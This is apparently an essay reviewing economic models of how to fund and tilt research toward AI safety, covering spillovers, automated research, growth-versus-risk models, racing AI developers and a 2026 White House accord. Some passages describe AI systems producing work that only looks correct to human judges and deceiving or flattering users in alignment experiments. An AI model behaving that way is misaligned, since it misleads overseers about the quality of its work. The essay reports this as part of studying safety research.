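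Taken strictly, the prediction that there will be no private research is wrong for AI safety as a whole. For example, *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which has released the software for the experiments for anyone to use. Companies may do some work of this kind because it helps their reputation and recruitment. But those benefits need not have much to do with the work's value to outsiders, so they don't ensure that companies do the right amount of research or choose the right projects.

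### Telling them apart

| Role of the safety work | Work that seems to fit | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Narrow or less autonomous systems | The safer system takes customers from the riskier one, especially when the riskier one becomes more expensive |
| Abatement | Misuse filters, monitors for AI agents | Companies use more of it when fines for harm rise and less when they fall |
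| Complement | Reliability, avoidance of everyday errors | Companies' own spending on it rises with their sales, without any policy |
| Public good | Theory of controlling superhuman systems, shared tests for dangerous behaviour | Outside funders pay for most of it, and fines have little effect on what companies spend |

A fall in harm per unit of output would not show which part safety research plays. Acemoglu and colleagues show that their original model, with its temporary subsidy, is equivalent to one in which clean innovation lowers the pollution intensity of overall production by moving tasks from dirty technology to clean. The sign to look for is customers leaving the old technology.

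Many methods also belong in more than one row. Training a model not to deceive people reassures the bank and protects strangers, and once the company publishes the method, its rivals can use it for free. The end of a large grant programme would be the most informative event. If the work was abatement or a public good, most of the researchers should leave. If they stay, the safer technology may have passed its tipping point, or companies may have resumed paying for work that they had let the grant pay for. The companies' safety spending before and during the programme would show which explanation is right.

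Most of what people now call AI safety research tests or modifies the systems that capabilities researchers build. The replacement case, the only one with a tipping point, therefore probably describes the smallest part of this research.

### Spillovers

In the original model, research on coal turbines doesn't help with solar panels, but in AI, work on capabilities can improve safety and vice versa. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of general data, makes models both more accurate and more robust. Safety work can also improve capabilities, since making a model more truthful partly means making it more accurate, and accuracy is a general capability. They warn that this kind of safety work can bring the dangers of AI closer, and suggest working on honesty or calibration (how well a model's confidence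 matches its accuracy) instead.

Acemoglu and colleagues allow for spillovers in a footnote. Clean researchers no longer build only on last period's clean machines. They build on a stock of knowledge f_c(A_c, A_d) that draws on both technologies and doubles when both double:

A_c (this period) = (1 + γη_c s_c) × f_c(A_c, A_d).

The paper's results still hold if the two arguments of f_c have an elasticity of substitution above 1 when clean technology is far ahead. This means that clean research can build on its own knowledge after dirty research has stopped. If clean scientists needed new dirty machines to study, their progress would stall once all scientists had moved to clean research.

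It's disputed whether AI safety meets this condition. Some researchers believe they need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require them, and that safety researchers can rely on the rest of the field to supply better systems. The second reply works only while the rest of the field is large. A shift toward safety big enough to pass a tipping point would remove the researchers who supply those systems.

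The footnote sets no matching condition for knowledge that flows from clean research into dirty technology, and the model seems to need one. Suppose that all scientists work on clean machines, which improve by 10 percent a period, and that dirty machines, once behind, close a tenth of the gap each period by borrowing from clean research. Clean machines then never become more than about twice as good as dirty ones. As the ratio approaches 2:1, dirty machines also improve by almost 10 percent a period, even though nobody is working on them. Dirty output grows at the same rate, and a disaster follows. A funder of AI safety faces the same danger if the work it pays for keeps improving the risky systems. The size of the danger depends on how large the spillovers are, which researchers have only begun to measure.

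Spillovers into capabilities can also reduce the downsides of using compute for safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who fixes the share of an AI company's compute that goes to safety without knowing how safety research works. If the safety work also advances capability, customers lose less and new models are delayed less, so the regulator can set a higher share. In one comparison, not knowing whether there was a spillover could raise the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points. Learning in advance whether safety research was productive didn't reduce that figure.

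### When AI does the research

AI systems that do research raise both η_c and η_d, the productivity of safety and capabilities research, but relative profit depends mainly on the ratio between them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI research as a range of tasks, some of which only humans can do. Those tasks limit how much automating the others can speed up research. If AI took over work that filled three quarters of capabilities researchers' time, and did it almost instantly, each of them could produce four times as much. If it took over only half of safety researchers' work, they could produce twice as much, and η_c/η_d would fall from 1 to 1/2.

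Two papers give good reasons to expect a gap in that direction. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) compares capabilities research with alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A capabilities researcher trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment researcher who wants to know whether a powerful system would misbehave when the stakes are high can't safely let it try, and has to judge from substitutes such as tests on weaker models. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds that capabilities researchers show what a system can do, whereas alignment researchers have to show that nobody can make it do certain things. They learn more from the 0.1 percent of cases in which a system fails than from its score of 99.9 percent.

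Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that are harder to find than human ones, because training rewards them for work that looks right to human judges. In the energy model, a scientist earns nothing unless the machine improves, but a funder of alignment research may pay for results that only seem to be improvements, and so attract many researchers without getting much safety.

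The best evidence that safety research can speed up too comes from Anthropic, which had Claude look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in smaller models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Claude closed between 26 and 96 percent of the distance to a perfect score. On deception it averaged 85 percent, against 20 percent for experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after a test. The methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The full account, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

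η_c may rise quickly where a good test exists and slowly where the work depends on judgement. Failures that are easy to test for are often ones that customers can notice too, so AI may give the biggest speedup to the safety research that least needs a subsidy.

The effect on a tilt can be large. Take the replacement case with ε = 3 and α = 1/3, and suppose that a past subsidy has made safer systems 30 percent better than riskier ones, well past the tipping point of 1.02. While all researchers work on the safer systems, the profit ratio is

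(η_c/η_d) × (1+γη_c)^(1/3) × (A_c/A_d)^(4/3) = 1 × 1.032 × 1.419 ≈ 1.46,

so safety research pays 46 percent more and nobody needs a subsidy to stay. Now let AI quadruple the productivity of capabilities research and double that of safety research, so that a field with all the researchers improves by 40 or 20 percent a period instead of 10. The ratio becomes 0.5 × 1.063 × 1.419 ≈ 0.75. Safety research pays 25 percent less, and everyone leaves. A tilt that had outlasted its subsidy reverses because the tipping point has moved from 1.02 to 1.83.

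A funder who responded at once would need a subsidy of about 58 percent, declining over two periods. Responding one period late would raise that to 147 percent over four periods, and responding two periods late would raise it to 287 percent over six. If AI instead speeds up safety research more, with the same two factors swapped, the opposite happens. Safer systems that were only half as good as risky ones would then need a subsidy of 34 percent for one period, compared with 160 percent for eight periods before automation.

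If safety and capabilities research are complements, faster automation of capabilities research has the opposite effect on the market. Safety research becomes the bottleneck, so its share of researchers rises from a half to two thirds without any policy. If safety research is abatement, the market does nothing to supply it, and the share of researchers needed to hold damage constant rises from about a third to about a half. This doubles the safety tax from 50 to 100 percent.

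The abatement figures illustrate why Cotton-Barratt calls the safety tax for AI unusually dynamic. The tax depends on which field AI automates first. Cotton-Barratt expects it to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. AI systems at that stage may be excellent at research in one field and bad at it in the other, while more capable systems could probably do both well. Safety research might get ahead, but capabilities research has the advantage of better metrics.

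This suggests that a temporary subsidy could also pay for better tests or research tools. In the profit ratio, doubling η_c has about the same effect as a 100 percent subsidy, so such a grant could have roughly the effect of a large wage subsidy, and the tools would remain when the grant ends. The advantage lasts only until capabilities researchers get better tools of their own.

### Two meanings of a lasting tilt

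A shift toward safety research can last in two senses: researchers can continue with safety after the support ends, or enough safety work can go on until the danger is over, whoever pays for it. If safety research acts as abatement or a public good, only the second is possible, so the length of the dangerous period matters more than any tipping point.

Suppose the hazard rate, the yearly probability of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, is 4 percent. A ten-year programme halves the rate, which returns to 4 percent when the programme ends. If the danger lasts ten years, the programme raises the chance of survival from 67 to 82 percent, as much as a permanent programme would. If the danger lasts fifty years, the ten-year programme raises the chance only from 14 to 17 percent, while a permanent one would raise it to 37 percent.

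In Gan's main scenario, the danger ends after a takeoff period of about 18 months, because Gan assumes that an AI system that surpasses top experts and is still under control can help align its successors. Safety knowledge reduces every later hazard and keeps its value, so early work protects against more of the danger than late work. In the best schedule Gan found that doesn't slow capabilities research, the company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and returns to the original 5 percent halfway through the rise in capability. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, while a constant share with the same cost to customers cuts it to 58 percent. In a variant where the danger continues after the takeoff period, a constant share of about the same size leaves the probability at 99 percent.

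Shifting resources from capabilities research to safety can change how long the danger lasts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when capabilities advance twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI systems before the next one replaces it. Slower progress gives them more time, but it also exposes the world for longer to whatever risk each level of capability carries. Gan shows that if safety researchers learn nothing in the extra time, moving a constant share of compute from capabilities research to safety makes a catastrophe more likely.

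## Growth models that divide research between consumption and safety

If safety research acts as abatement or a public good, someone has to pay for it for as long as the danger lasts. One group of growth models gives a reason to expect that people will become more willing to pay as they grow richer, because additional consumption becomes worth less to them and staying alive becomes worth more. The best division of scientists between research that increases consumption and research that improves safety can therefore shift toward safety, even if nothing about the research itself has changed.

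### Richer people take fewer risks

The economist Charles Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, introduces the idea with a model of growth as Russian roulette. Each generation chooses whether to do research. If it does, its consumption will probably rise by a fraction g, but with a small probability p the research kills everyone. The research is worth the risk if, approximately,

g > p/(1−p) × V,

where V is the value of a period of life, as a multiple of consumption in that period.

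Whether V rises with wealth depends on the curvature of utility, θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. When θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. For any θ other than 1,

V = U × c^(θ−1) − 1/(θ−1),

where c is consumption and U is a constant that reflects how much people value being alive at all.

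Suppose θ is 2, c starts at 1 and V starts at 4, so U is 5. Each round of research raises consumption by 2 percent and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, so it is worth doing while V is below 20. V reaches 20 when consumption is about 4.2 times its starting level, and from then on no generation does research. If θ is 1 instead, V is 4 plus the natural logarithm of c, and research stops only after consumption has grown by a factor of several million. If θ is 0.5 and U is 0, V is always 2 and research never stops.

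Jones's fuller model, which builds on Acemoglu's, adds a second kind of research that saves lives, such as work on medicines or airbags. Mortality is h^(−b), where h is the amount of life-saving goods per person and b measures how well they work. Suppose b is 0.5, and consumption and life-saving goods both grow by 2 percent a year. Mortality then falls by 1 percent a year, which leaves fewer deaths to prevent. If θ is 2, V eventually rises by 2 percent a year, which more than offsets the fall in mortality, so a planner keeps moving scientists from consumption to life-saving research. If θ is 1.25, V eventually rises by only half a percent a year, and the planner moves them back. In general, the planner shifts scientists toward life-saving research when θ is greater than 1 + b and toward consumption research when it is smaller.

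In one of Jones's examples, concern for safety slows consumption growth from 4 percent a year to 1 percent. It never stops growth in this model, because research can make people safer as well as richer.

### Aschenbrenner's hazard function

Medicines don't make the world more dangerous, and neither does consumption in Jones's fuller model. In a 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner changed both the danger and its cause. The danger is now a catastrophe that ends civilisation, and the hazard rate is

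δ = k × C^a × H^(−b),

where C is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods and k is a constant. The exponents a and b measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and safety goods lower it. Scientists and workers each divide between the two sectors. The formula uses totals because the chance that an engineered virus escapes, for instance, depends on how much dangerous biotechnology there is in the world, however many people share it.

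The difference a − b is the scale effect. Doubling both C and H multiplies the hazard rate by 2^(a−b), which is a 7 percent increase when a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, as in Aschenbrenner's simulation. If a society keeps a fixed share of its people working on safety, growth lowers the hazard rate when a is smaller than b and raises it without limit when a is larger.

Aschenbrenner suspects that a is larger, because technological risk seems to have grown over the past century while the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen from almost nothing. The evidence is thin, as he concedes, since nobody has good data on either trend.

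A planner doesn't have to keep the share fixed, however. The best ratio of safety workers to consumption workers is

bL/(1 − aL),

where L is the hazard rate times the value of the future, in years of consumption. If a catastrophe would cost the equivalent of 50 years of consumption and the hazard rate is 0.1 percent, L is 0.05 and about 1.5 percent of workers should be in safety. If L rises to 1, the share is a third, and if L rises to 2, it is three quarters.

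L rises because the hazard rate grows and because richer people value their lives more. With θ above 1, the planner moves people into safety work quickly enough that the hazard rate eventually falls toward zero, and civilisation has some chance of surviving indefinitely. With θ at or below 1, the planner still moves people into safety work, but the hazard rate settles at a positive level, so a catastrophe eventually happens. Most estimates of θ from how people save, work and invest are above 1.

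No allocation can prevent catastrophe if (a − b)/b exceeds r. Here r is the long-run growth in output per person that results from each 1 percent of population growth, because more people have more ideas. Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 for r. Suppose a is 0.75, b is 0.4, r is 0.5 and population grows by 1 percent a year. Even with nearly everyone working on safety, the scale effect raises the hazard rate by 0.35 percent a year, while better safety technology lowers it by only 0.2 percent. Stopping population growth doesn't solve the problem, because safety technology then stops improving too and the hazard rate stays constant.

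### A slow shift

In the simulation, θ is 1.5, the present hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, and about 95 percent of workers produce consumption goods. The hazard rate rises for centuries and then falls, a pattern Aschenbrenner calls the existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. Civilisation's chance of surviving from today onward is 19.3 percent. If population growth doubles to 2 percent for 30 years, the economy becomes permanently larger, people sooner become rich enough to care about safety, and the chance rises to 20.8 percent. A 40-year boom followed by an equally long slump lowers the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points, because the boom adds risk without making anyone richer in the long run.

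The survival figures depend on the assumed hazard rate, so they only illustrate the mechanism. The timescale is more informative. Under these assumptions, a year of life is now worth 4 times a year's consumption. This ratio rises to 6.5 when consumption doubles, which takes 70 years at 1 percent growth. If AI becomes dangerous within the next decade, rising wealth will hardly have begun to shift research toward safety by then, unless AI makes people much richer first. The planner also moves workers into safety before it moves scientists, whereas Gan's best schedule puts the most safety research at the start.

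In the energy model, the same number of scientists always improves a technology by the same percentage, so a lead created by a temporary subsidy can last or grow. In Jones's and Aschenbrenner's models, ideas become harder to find as a field advances. If a subsidy raises the share of scientists in safety for a few years and the share then returns to its old level, the field slowly falls back toward the path it would have followed without the subsidy. No ideas are lost, but new ones come more slowly than they would have on that path. If the number of scientists grows by 1 percent a year and each finds ideas independently of the others, half of a small lead over that path disappears in about 70 years. If AI systems made the effective number of scientists grow by 10 percent a year, half would disappear in about seven years.

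These models therefore don't have the kind of tipping point found in the energy model. Research stays in safety because people have become rich enough to want it there, and a subsidy that ends before people are that rich has a mostly temporary effect.

### Speed and direction

According to a summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that today's risks are temporary. But he objects that Aschenbrenner ties risk to consumption, when technological growth plausibly drives the most worrying risks. If so, a society that decides to consume less has no strong reason to expect less danger.

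Aschenbrenner has since rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell, most recently in a December 2025 version. The hazard rate now depends on the level of technology, A, which moves along a single path. The total risk from any stretch of the path is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up across the stretch. Crossing the stretch twice as fast therefore halves the total risk. If a society stops at a dangerous level, it will eventually suffer a catastrophe, however low the yearly risk.

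This argument assumes that everything affecting risk accelerates together, so it considers the speed of technical change but not its direction. In their December 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example without that assumption. The hazard rate is A × x, where x represents protective tools and policies. These improve on their own schedule, so x falls as (1+t)^(−2) over time t. If A grows as (1+t)^0.5, the total risk is finite and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. If A grows as (1+t)^1.5 and the schedule for x is unchanged, the chance of survival is zero.

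People who want a tilt toward safety worry about this second case, in which capabilities accelerate and safety doesn't. A commenter in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* makes the related point that a society can raise the share of resources going to safety while keeping growth constant. The commenter thinks most people concerned about these risks are trying to do that rather than slow growth.

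Trammell and Aschenbrenner add policy by letting a planner give up some of the consumption that technology makes possible. If people consume a fraction x of it, the hazard rate is k × A^m × x^q, where A is the level of technology and q is larger than m. This answers part of Thorstad's objection, since better technology now directly raises the risk. But requiring q to exceed m is a strong assumption. If m is 1 and q is 2, a society that doubles its technology and keeps its consumption unchanged halves x, which halves the hazard rate. Better technology therefore always lets a society become safer without becoming poorer. It isn't obvious that this is true of AI. If the danger comes from a model that a company is still testing, people can't reduce it much by using fewer AI products.

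The paper also considers risks that come from developing a technology rather than from having it. If three experiments each carry a 5 percent risk, the total is about 14 percent whether they take three years or thirty, and only cancelling an experiment reduces it. If running experiments faster makes each one more dangerous, faster growth raises this kind of risk. There may then be a limit to the safest speed, but that speed is still above zero as long as existing technology carries some risk. *Strategy* (2026), from the newsletter 2PM, quotes the passage that contains these qualifications but concludes that society can only go forward. The paper's result supports the much weaker claim that some growth is safer than none, and it gives no reason to prefer capabilities research to safety research at any speed.

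### How much to spend on AI risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones uses the value of life to estimate what one-time risk of extinction people should accept for growth of 10 percent a year, and finds that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online commentary, adds the possibility of economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

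Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and calculates the best level of spending on safety. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, this comes to roughly 5 percent of GDP a year, if the spending removes the whole risk.

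In the paper's baseline, the risk of extinction is 1 percent, it materialises after ten years, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with other values, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk is small and money does little to reduce it.

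The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the model's assumed value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person at current US income, but lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but the cost of spending in ten-year periods, which overstates the value of safety tenfold. When both are measured in years, the same formula gives no spending at a 1 percent risk, 8.3 percent of GDP at 5 percent and 15.8 percent at 10 percent.

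Justifying large spending therefore requires a larger risk than Jones assumed. Many AI researchers think the risk is larger. In a survey that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, though these estimates were not specifically for the next ten years. A planner who cared about future generations would also spend more.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a planner would accept in return for AI that raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. With θ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 percent. The limit is 45 percent with θ at 1 and about 0.001 percent with θ at 2.

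This sensitivity comes partly from how much the planner values being alive. The published figures imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. At a θ of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Aschenbrenner used 4 times, and Jones's $10 million works out at about 4.5 times. Replacing 430 with 4 in the same formula raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 21 percent. So the model doesn't establish that a planner would reject all but the smallest risks.

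Growiec and Prettner's other main result is more robust. With θ at 1, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. With a year of life worth 4 times consumption, the figure is still about 75 percent. The planner is mostly protecting the enormous future wealth that safe AI would bring. Even when the risks are only 1 percent, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption. Growiec and Prettner contrast this with an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and call the underinvestment "colossal".

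The planner's figures are what it would pay to eliminate the risk entirely, which no available spending can do. Whether the world spends too little on safety research depends on how much risk another dollar of research removes. Growiec and Prettner don't model this effect, while Jones includes it as an assumption. If the research is even moderately effective, $50 million was far too little, since it is less than a cent per person, but the gap between actual spending and 10 percent of consumption doesn't measure the shortfall.

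### From a target to a subsidy

All these models describe what a planner, or a single person who represents everyone, would choose. None includes companies that choose between safety and capabilities for profit. The models can therefore give a target for the shift toward safety, such as a share of scientists or of GDP, but not the subsidy needed to reach it.

Suppose a planner wants a third of all researchers to work on safety, and the market puts 5 percent there. The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers has to rise by a factor of 9.5. If a 1 percent increase in the relative reward for safety work raises that ratio by 3 percent, a subsidy of about 112 percent is enough. If it raises the ratio by only 1 percent, the subsidy has to be 850 percent. The planner's problem does not determine which response is right.

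Wealth also affects private and public safety differently. A person who becomes richer can buy better medicine, which enlarges the market for medical research and gives companies a reason to make the shift that Jones's planner would make. But that person can't buy a noticeably lower chance of human extinction, so however much people come to value their lives, their money reaches research on catastrophic risks only if governments or donors collect it. Aschenbrenner accepts this, and warns that the Kuznets curve doesn't predict what any particular country will do, because protection from such risks is a global public good. He means the curve as a rough guide to what institutions might aim for over a very long time.

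The decision may rest with far fewer people. Growiec and Prettner expect political leaders and the heads of AI companies to make it, and suspect that these leaders are unusually willing to take risks or feel forced to by competition. Growing public caution would then have little effect on research unless the public could change the rules these leaders work under.

Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. In the terms of the energy model, this combines a tax on the dirty input with a subsidy for clean research, and its revenue would grow with the industry. But a GPU tax falls on computing power, not harm, so GPUs that analyze hospital scans would be taxed at the same rate as GPUs that run a dangerous agent. Bayesian Investor's *compute tax* (2026), which defends such a tax as emergency revenue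 for a social safety net, concedes that it has significant deadweight costs, meaning that it prevents useful activity without raising any money from it. Safety researchers also need GPUs, so unless the government exempted them, part of their grant money would go toward the tax.

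## Models of rival AI developers and of regulating a risky research path

A GPU tax would fall mostly on the few companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies watch one another closely, and each expects a large reward for finishing first. Each one's speed adds to a risk that all of them face. The planner models leave out this rivalry, as does the energy model, in which nobody earns more by finishing before somebody else. The companies also use the same chips for safety and capabilities research, so a company that receives a grant for one can move its own resources to the other.

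### Speed against safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" when AGI arrives but delays its arrival.

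If the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry as a whole puts more into speed, and the risk of doom rises. One reason is that adding rivals lowers the value of a company's safety work faster than the value of its speed. Its safety work matters mainly if it wins, while speed raises its chance of winning, and does so by a larger percentage when there are more rivals. If that chance is proportional to the company's speed, going 10 percent faster raises it by about 5 percent with one equal rival and by about 9 percent with nine.

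When enough companies compete, AGI becomes a bad bet for all of them, but they race anyway. Dziuda argues, in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while building it, and why they ask for rules that would bind everybody.

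More resources per company always bring AGI closer, but their effect on risk depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the point at which the bet turns bad. Below that number, more resources make doom less likely when AGI arrives, and above it they make doom more likely. A plausible reason is that companies discount future payoffs, so bringing AGI closer gives them more to protect if they expect a gain but makes winning more urgent if they expect a loss.

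A limit on compute can backfire in a market with few companies, because they would have used part of the compute for safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Dziuda also sees merit in a public AGI project that puts safety first and in credible commitments to caution, since rivals slow down when one company makes such a commitment. Each of these policies helps only in some market conditions.

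*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can either hasten or delay deployment. The advantage of moving first can lead companies to deploy AI too early, especially when their systems rely on similar technology. But a company may also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments, and then too few companies deploy.

### Dearer compute and unequal rivals

Whether a GPU tax would make AI safer depends on what companies cut when compute becomes more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each company buy compute and divide it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s). Performance is p = B × X_p^β. The odds that the company avoids causing a disaster are

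s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ),

where A and B are constants, α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A company's chance of winning is its share of total performance. It collects the prize if it wins and nobody causes a disaster, and every company pays a cost if somebody does.

When companies are identical, more expensive compute increases safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Multiplying both uses of compute by c multiplies the odds of safety by c^(α−θβ), so when θ is above that threshold, the industry is safer if it uses less compute.

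In an example with two identical companies, α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, so s is proportional to √X_s/X_p. A disaster does each company damage equal to half the value of the prize, and each company initially has odds of 19 to 1 of not causing one. In equilibrium, each uses three times as much compute for performance as for safety, say 30 units and 10, and the chance that at least one company causes a disaster is 9.8 percent. If the price of compute doubles, they cut performance to 16.7 units and safety to 4.3, and the chance of disaster falls to 8.4 percent. With θ at 0.5 and the same initial risk, doubling the price raises the chance of disaster to 10.9 percent, because the lost safety work matters more than the slower progress.

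Jensen and colleagues point out that far less research has been done on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. Until somebody measures θ, it is uncertain even whether a GPU tax would raise or lower safety.

Whether it is better to subsidize the leading company or the laggard depends on θ. If θ is high, a closer race gives both companies a reason to neglect safety, while helping the leader reduces the competitive pressure on it. In one comparison, where the leader is twice as productive and the subsidy halves one company's compute price, helping the leader is the best policy for moderately high θ. For even higher θ, helping the leader is still better than helping the laggard, but offering no subsidy is best. If θ is low, safety reduces performance only slightly, and helping the laggard can be better because the laggard is the company that neglects safety if it falls further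 behind.

A large enough subsidy to a single company brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend on safety. Smaller subsidies to the same company can increase the risk. The effect of the large subsidy depends on the prize having a fixed size. If the winner gains more from a more capable system, it has a reason to keep improving performance even without rivals.

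Subsidising the company that cares most about safety is also not always the best choice. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one company wrongly thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to subsidise its competitor. When the companies' beliefs differ only modestly, the subsidy can do more good at the less careful company, which would otherwise skimp on safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, so they are not proven to hold in general.

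### Where the pressure to race comes from

Gan asks how much of AI companies' hurry comes from racing each other. In the scenario with three companies and an 18-month takeoff period, a company's hurdle is the cut in cumulative hazard that would persuade it to accept one more month of delay. If the companies chose a common pace, their hurdle would be the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month. A company that chooses alone counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, so it requires a cut three times as large, or 0.75 percent. Competition for the commercial prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, bringing the total to about 8.3 percent, or 33 times the hurdle under a common pace.

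The 7.5 points come from calibration rather than measurement, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half of their compute into capabilities research, as the scenario assumes. The calculation does show that discounting and the neglect of harm to rivals are far too weak to explain racing that fast in this scenario.

The two forces also strengthen each other. A common rule on research would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. Removing only the contest lowers it to 12 percent, and only making each company count all the hazard it creates lowers it to 33 percent. The contest therefore accounts for 91 percent of the drop from 75 to 6 if it is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second, an average of 65 percent. When the race carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest's average share falls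 to 44 percent.

Taken literally, the common rule cuts capabilities research to 0.06 percent of compute. The companies' payoffs leave out what they earn from customers along the way, so a real agreement might cut capabilities research much less.

As in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the number of companies matters. Two companies would put 11 percent of compute into capabilities research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 53 percent. Four would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the probability would be 81 percent. When one company cuts back, the others do too, but not by much. If one of three companies cuts its share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That drop is about a quarter of the drop when the same rule binds all three.

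Gan's other remedy is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each company would bear the full hazard of its research because that research would move everyone forward. The companies would therefore slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, open releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

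### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, keep an internal team that checks the controls, use an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

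The accord doesn't limit speed, so Gan concludes that it leaves the hurdle unchanged and won't slow the race. Turning the four layers into law wouldn't change that.

The audits could still lead companies to do more safety research. If every company put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though racing companies would raise their capabilities research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, leaving none to serve customers. The same safety share combined with a common rule on research would bring the probability down to 4 percent. If safety research instead became 25 percent more productive, the probability would fall to 66 percent. It would fall to 63 percent if the companies didn't speed up in response.

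Rival developers speed up because another month of delay removes less hazard when safety is better. Across the productivity improvements that Gan tests, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

### Slowing down together

A common rule needs someone to enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would restrain themselves in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. The companies share a risk of disaster while the more advanced one is above the threshold, and face no risk otherwise. They can race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping level with the threshold.

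Suppose that at full speed a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 30 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25 percent, and the threshold rises half as fast as capabilities can. Profits then grow by 5 percent a year if both companies race and by 2.5 percent if both pace, so racing adds 2.5 percentage points of growth. If the disaster risk above the threshold is a constant rate below 2.5 percent a year, permanent pacing can't last. If the rate is higher, pacing can last as long as each company expects the other to pace too.

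But racing can also sustain itself until the risk reaches 15 percent a year. A company that slows down alone gives up half of its 30 points of growth and escapes the danger only temporarily, because its rival keeps racing. Between 2.5 and 15 percent, the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other, as it does for scientists near the tipping point of the energy model. Above 15 percent, a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

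Faster safety progress lowers both limits. If a subsidy made the threshold rise at four fifths of full speed instead of half, they would fall to 1 and 6 percent. At a risk of 8 percent a year, racing would have been an equilibrium before the subsidy and would no longer be one afterwards. (When the danger builds up gradually above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.)

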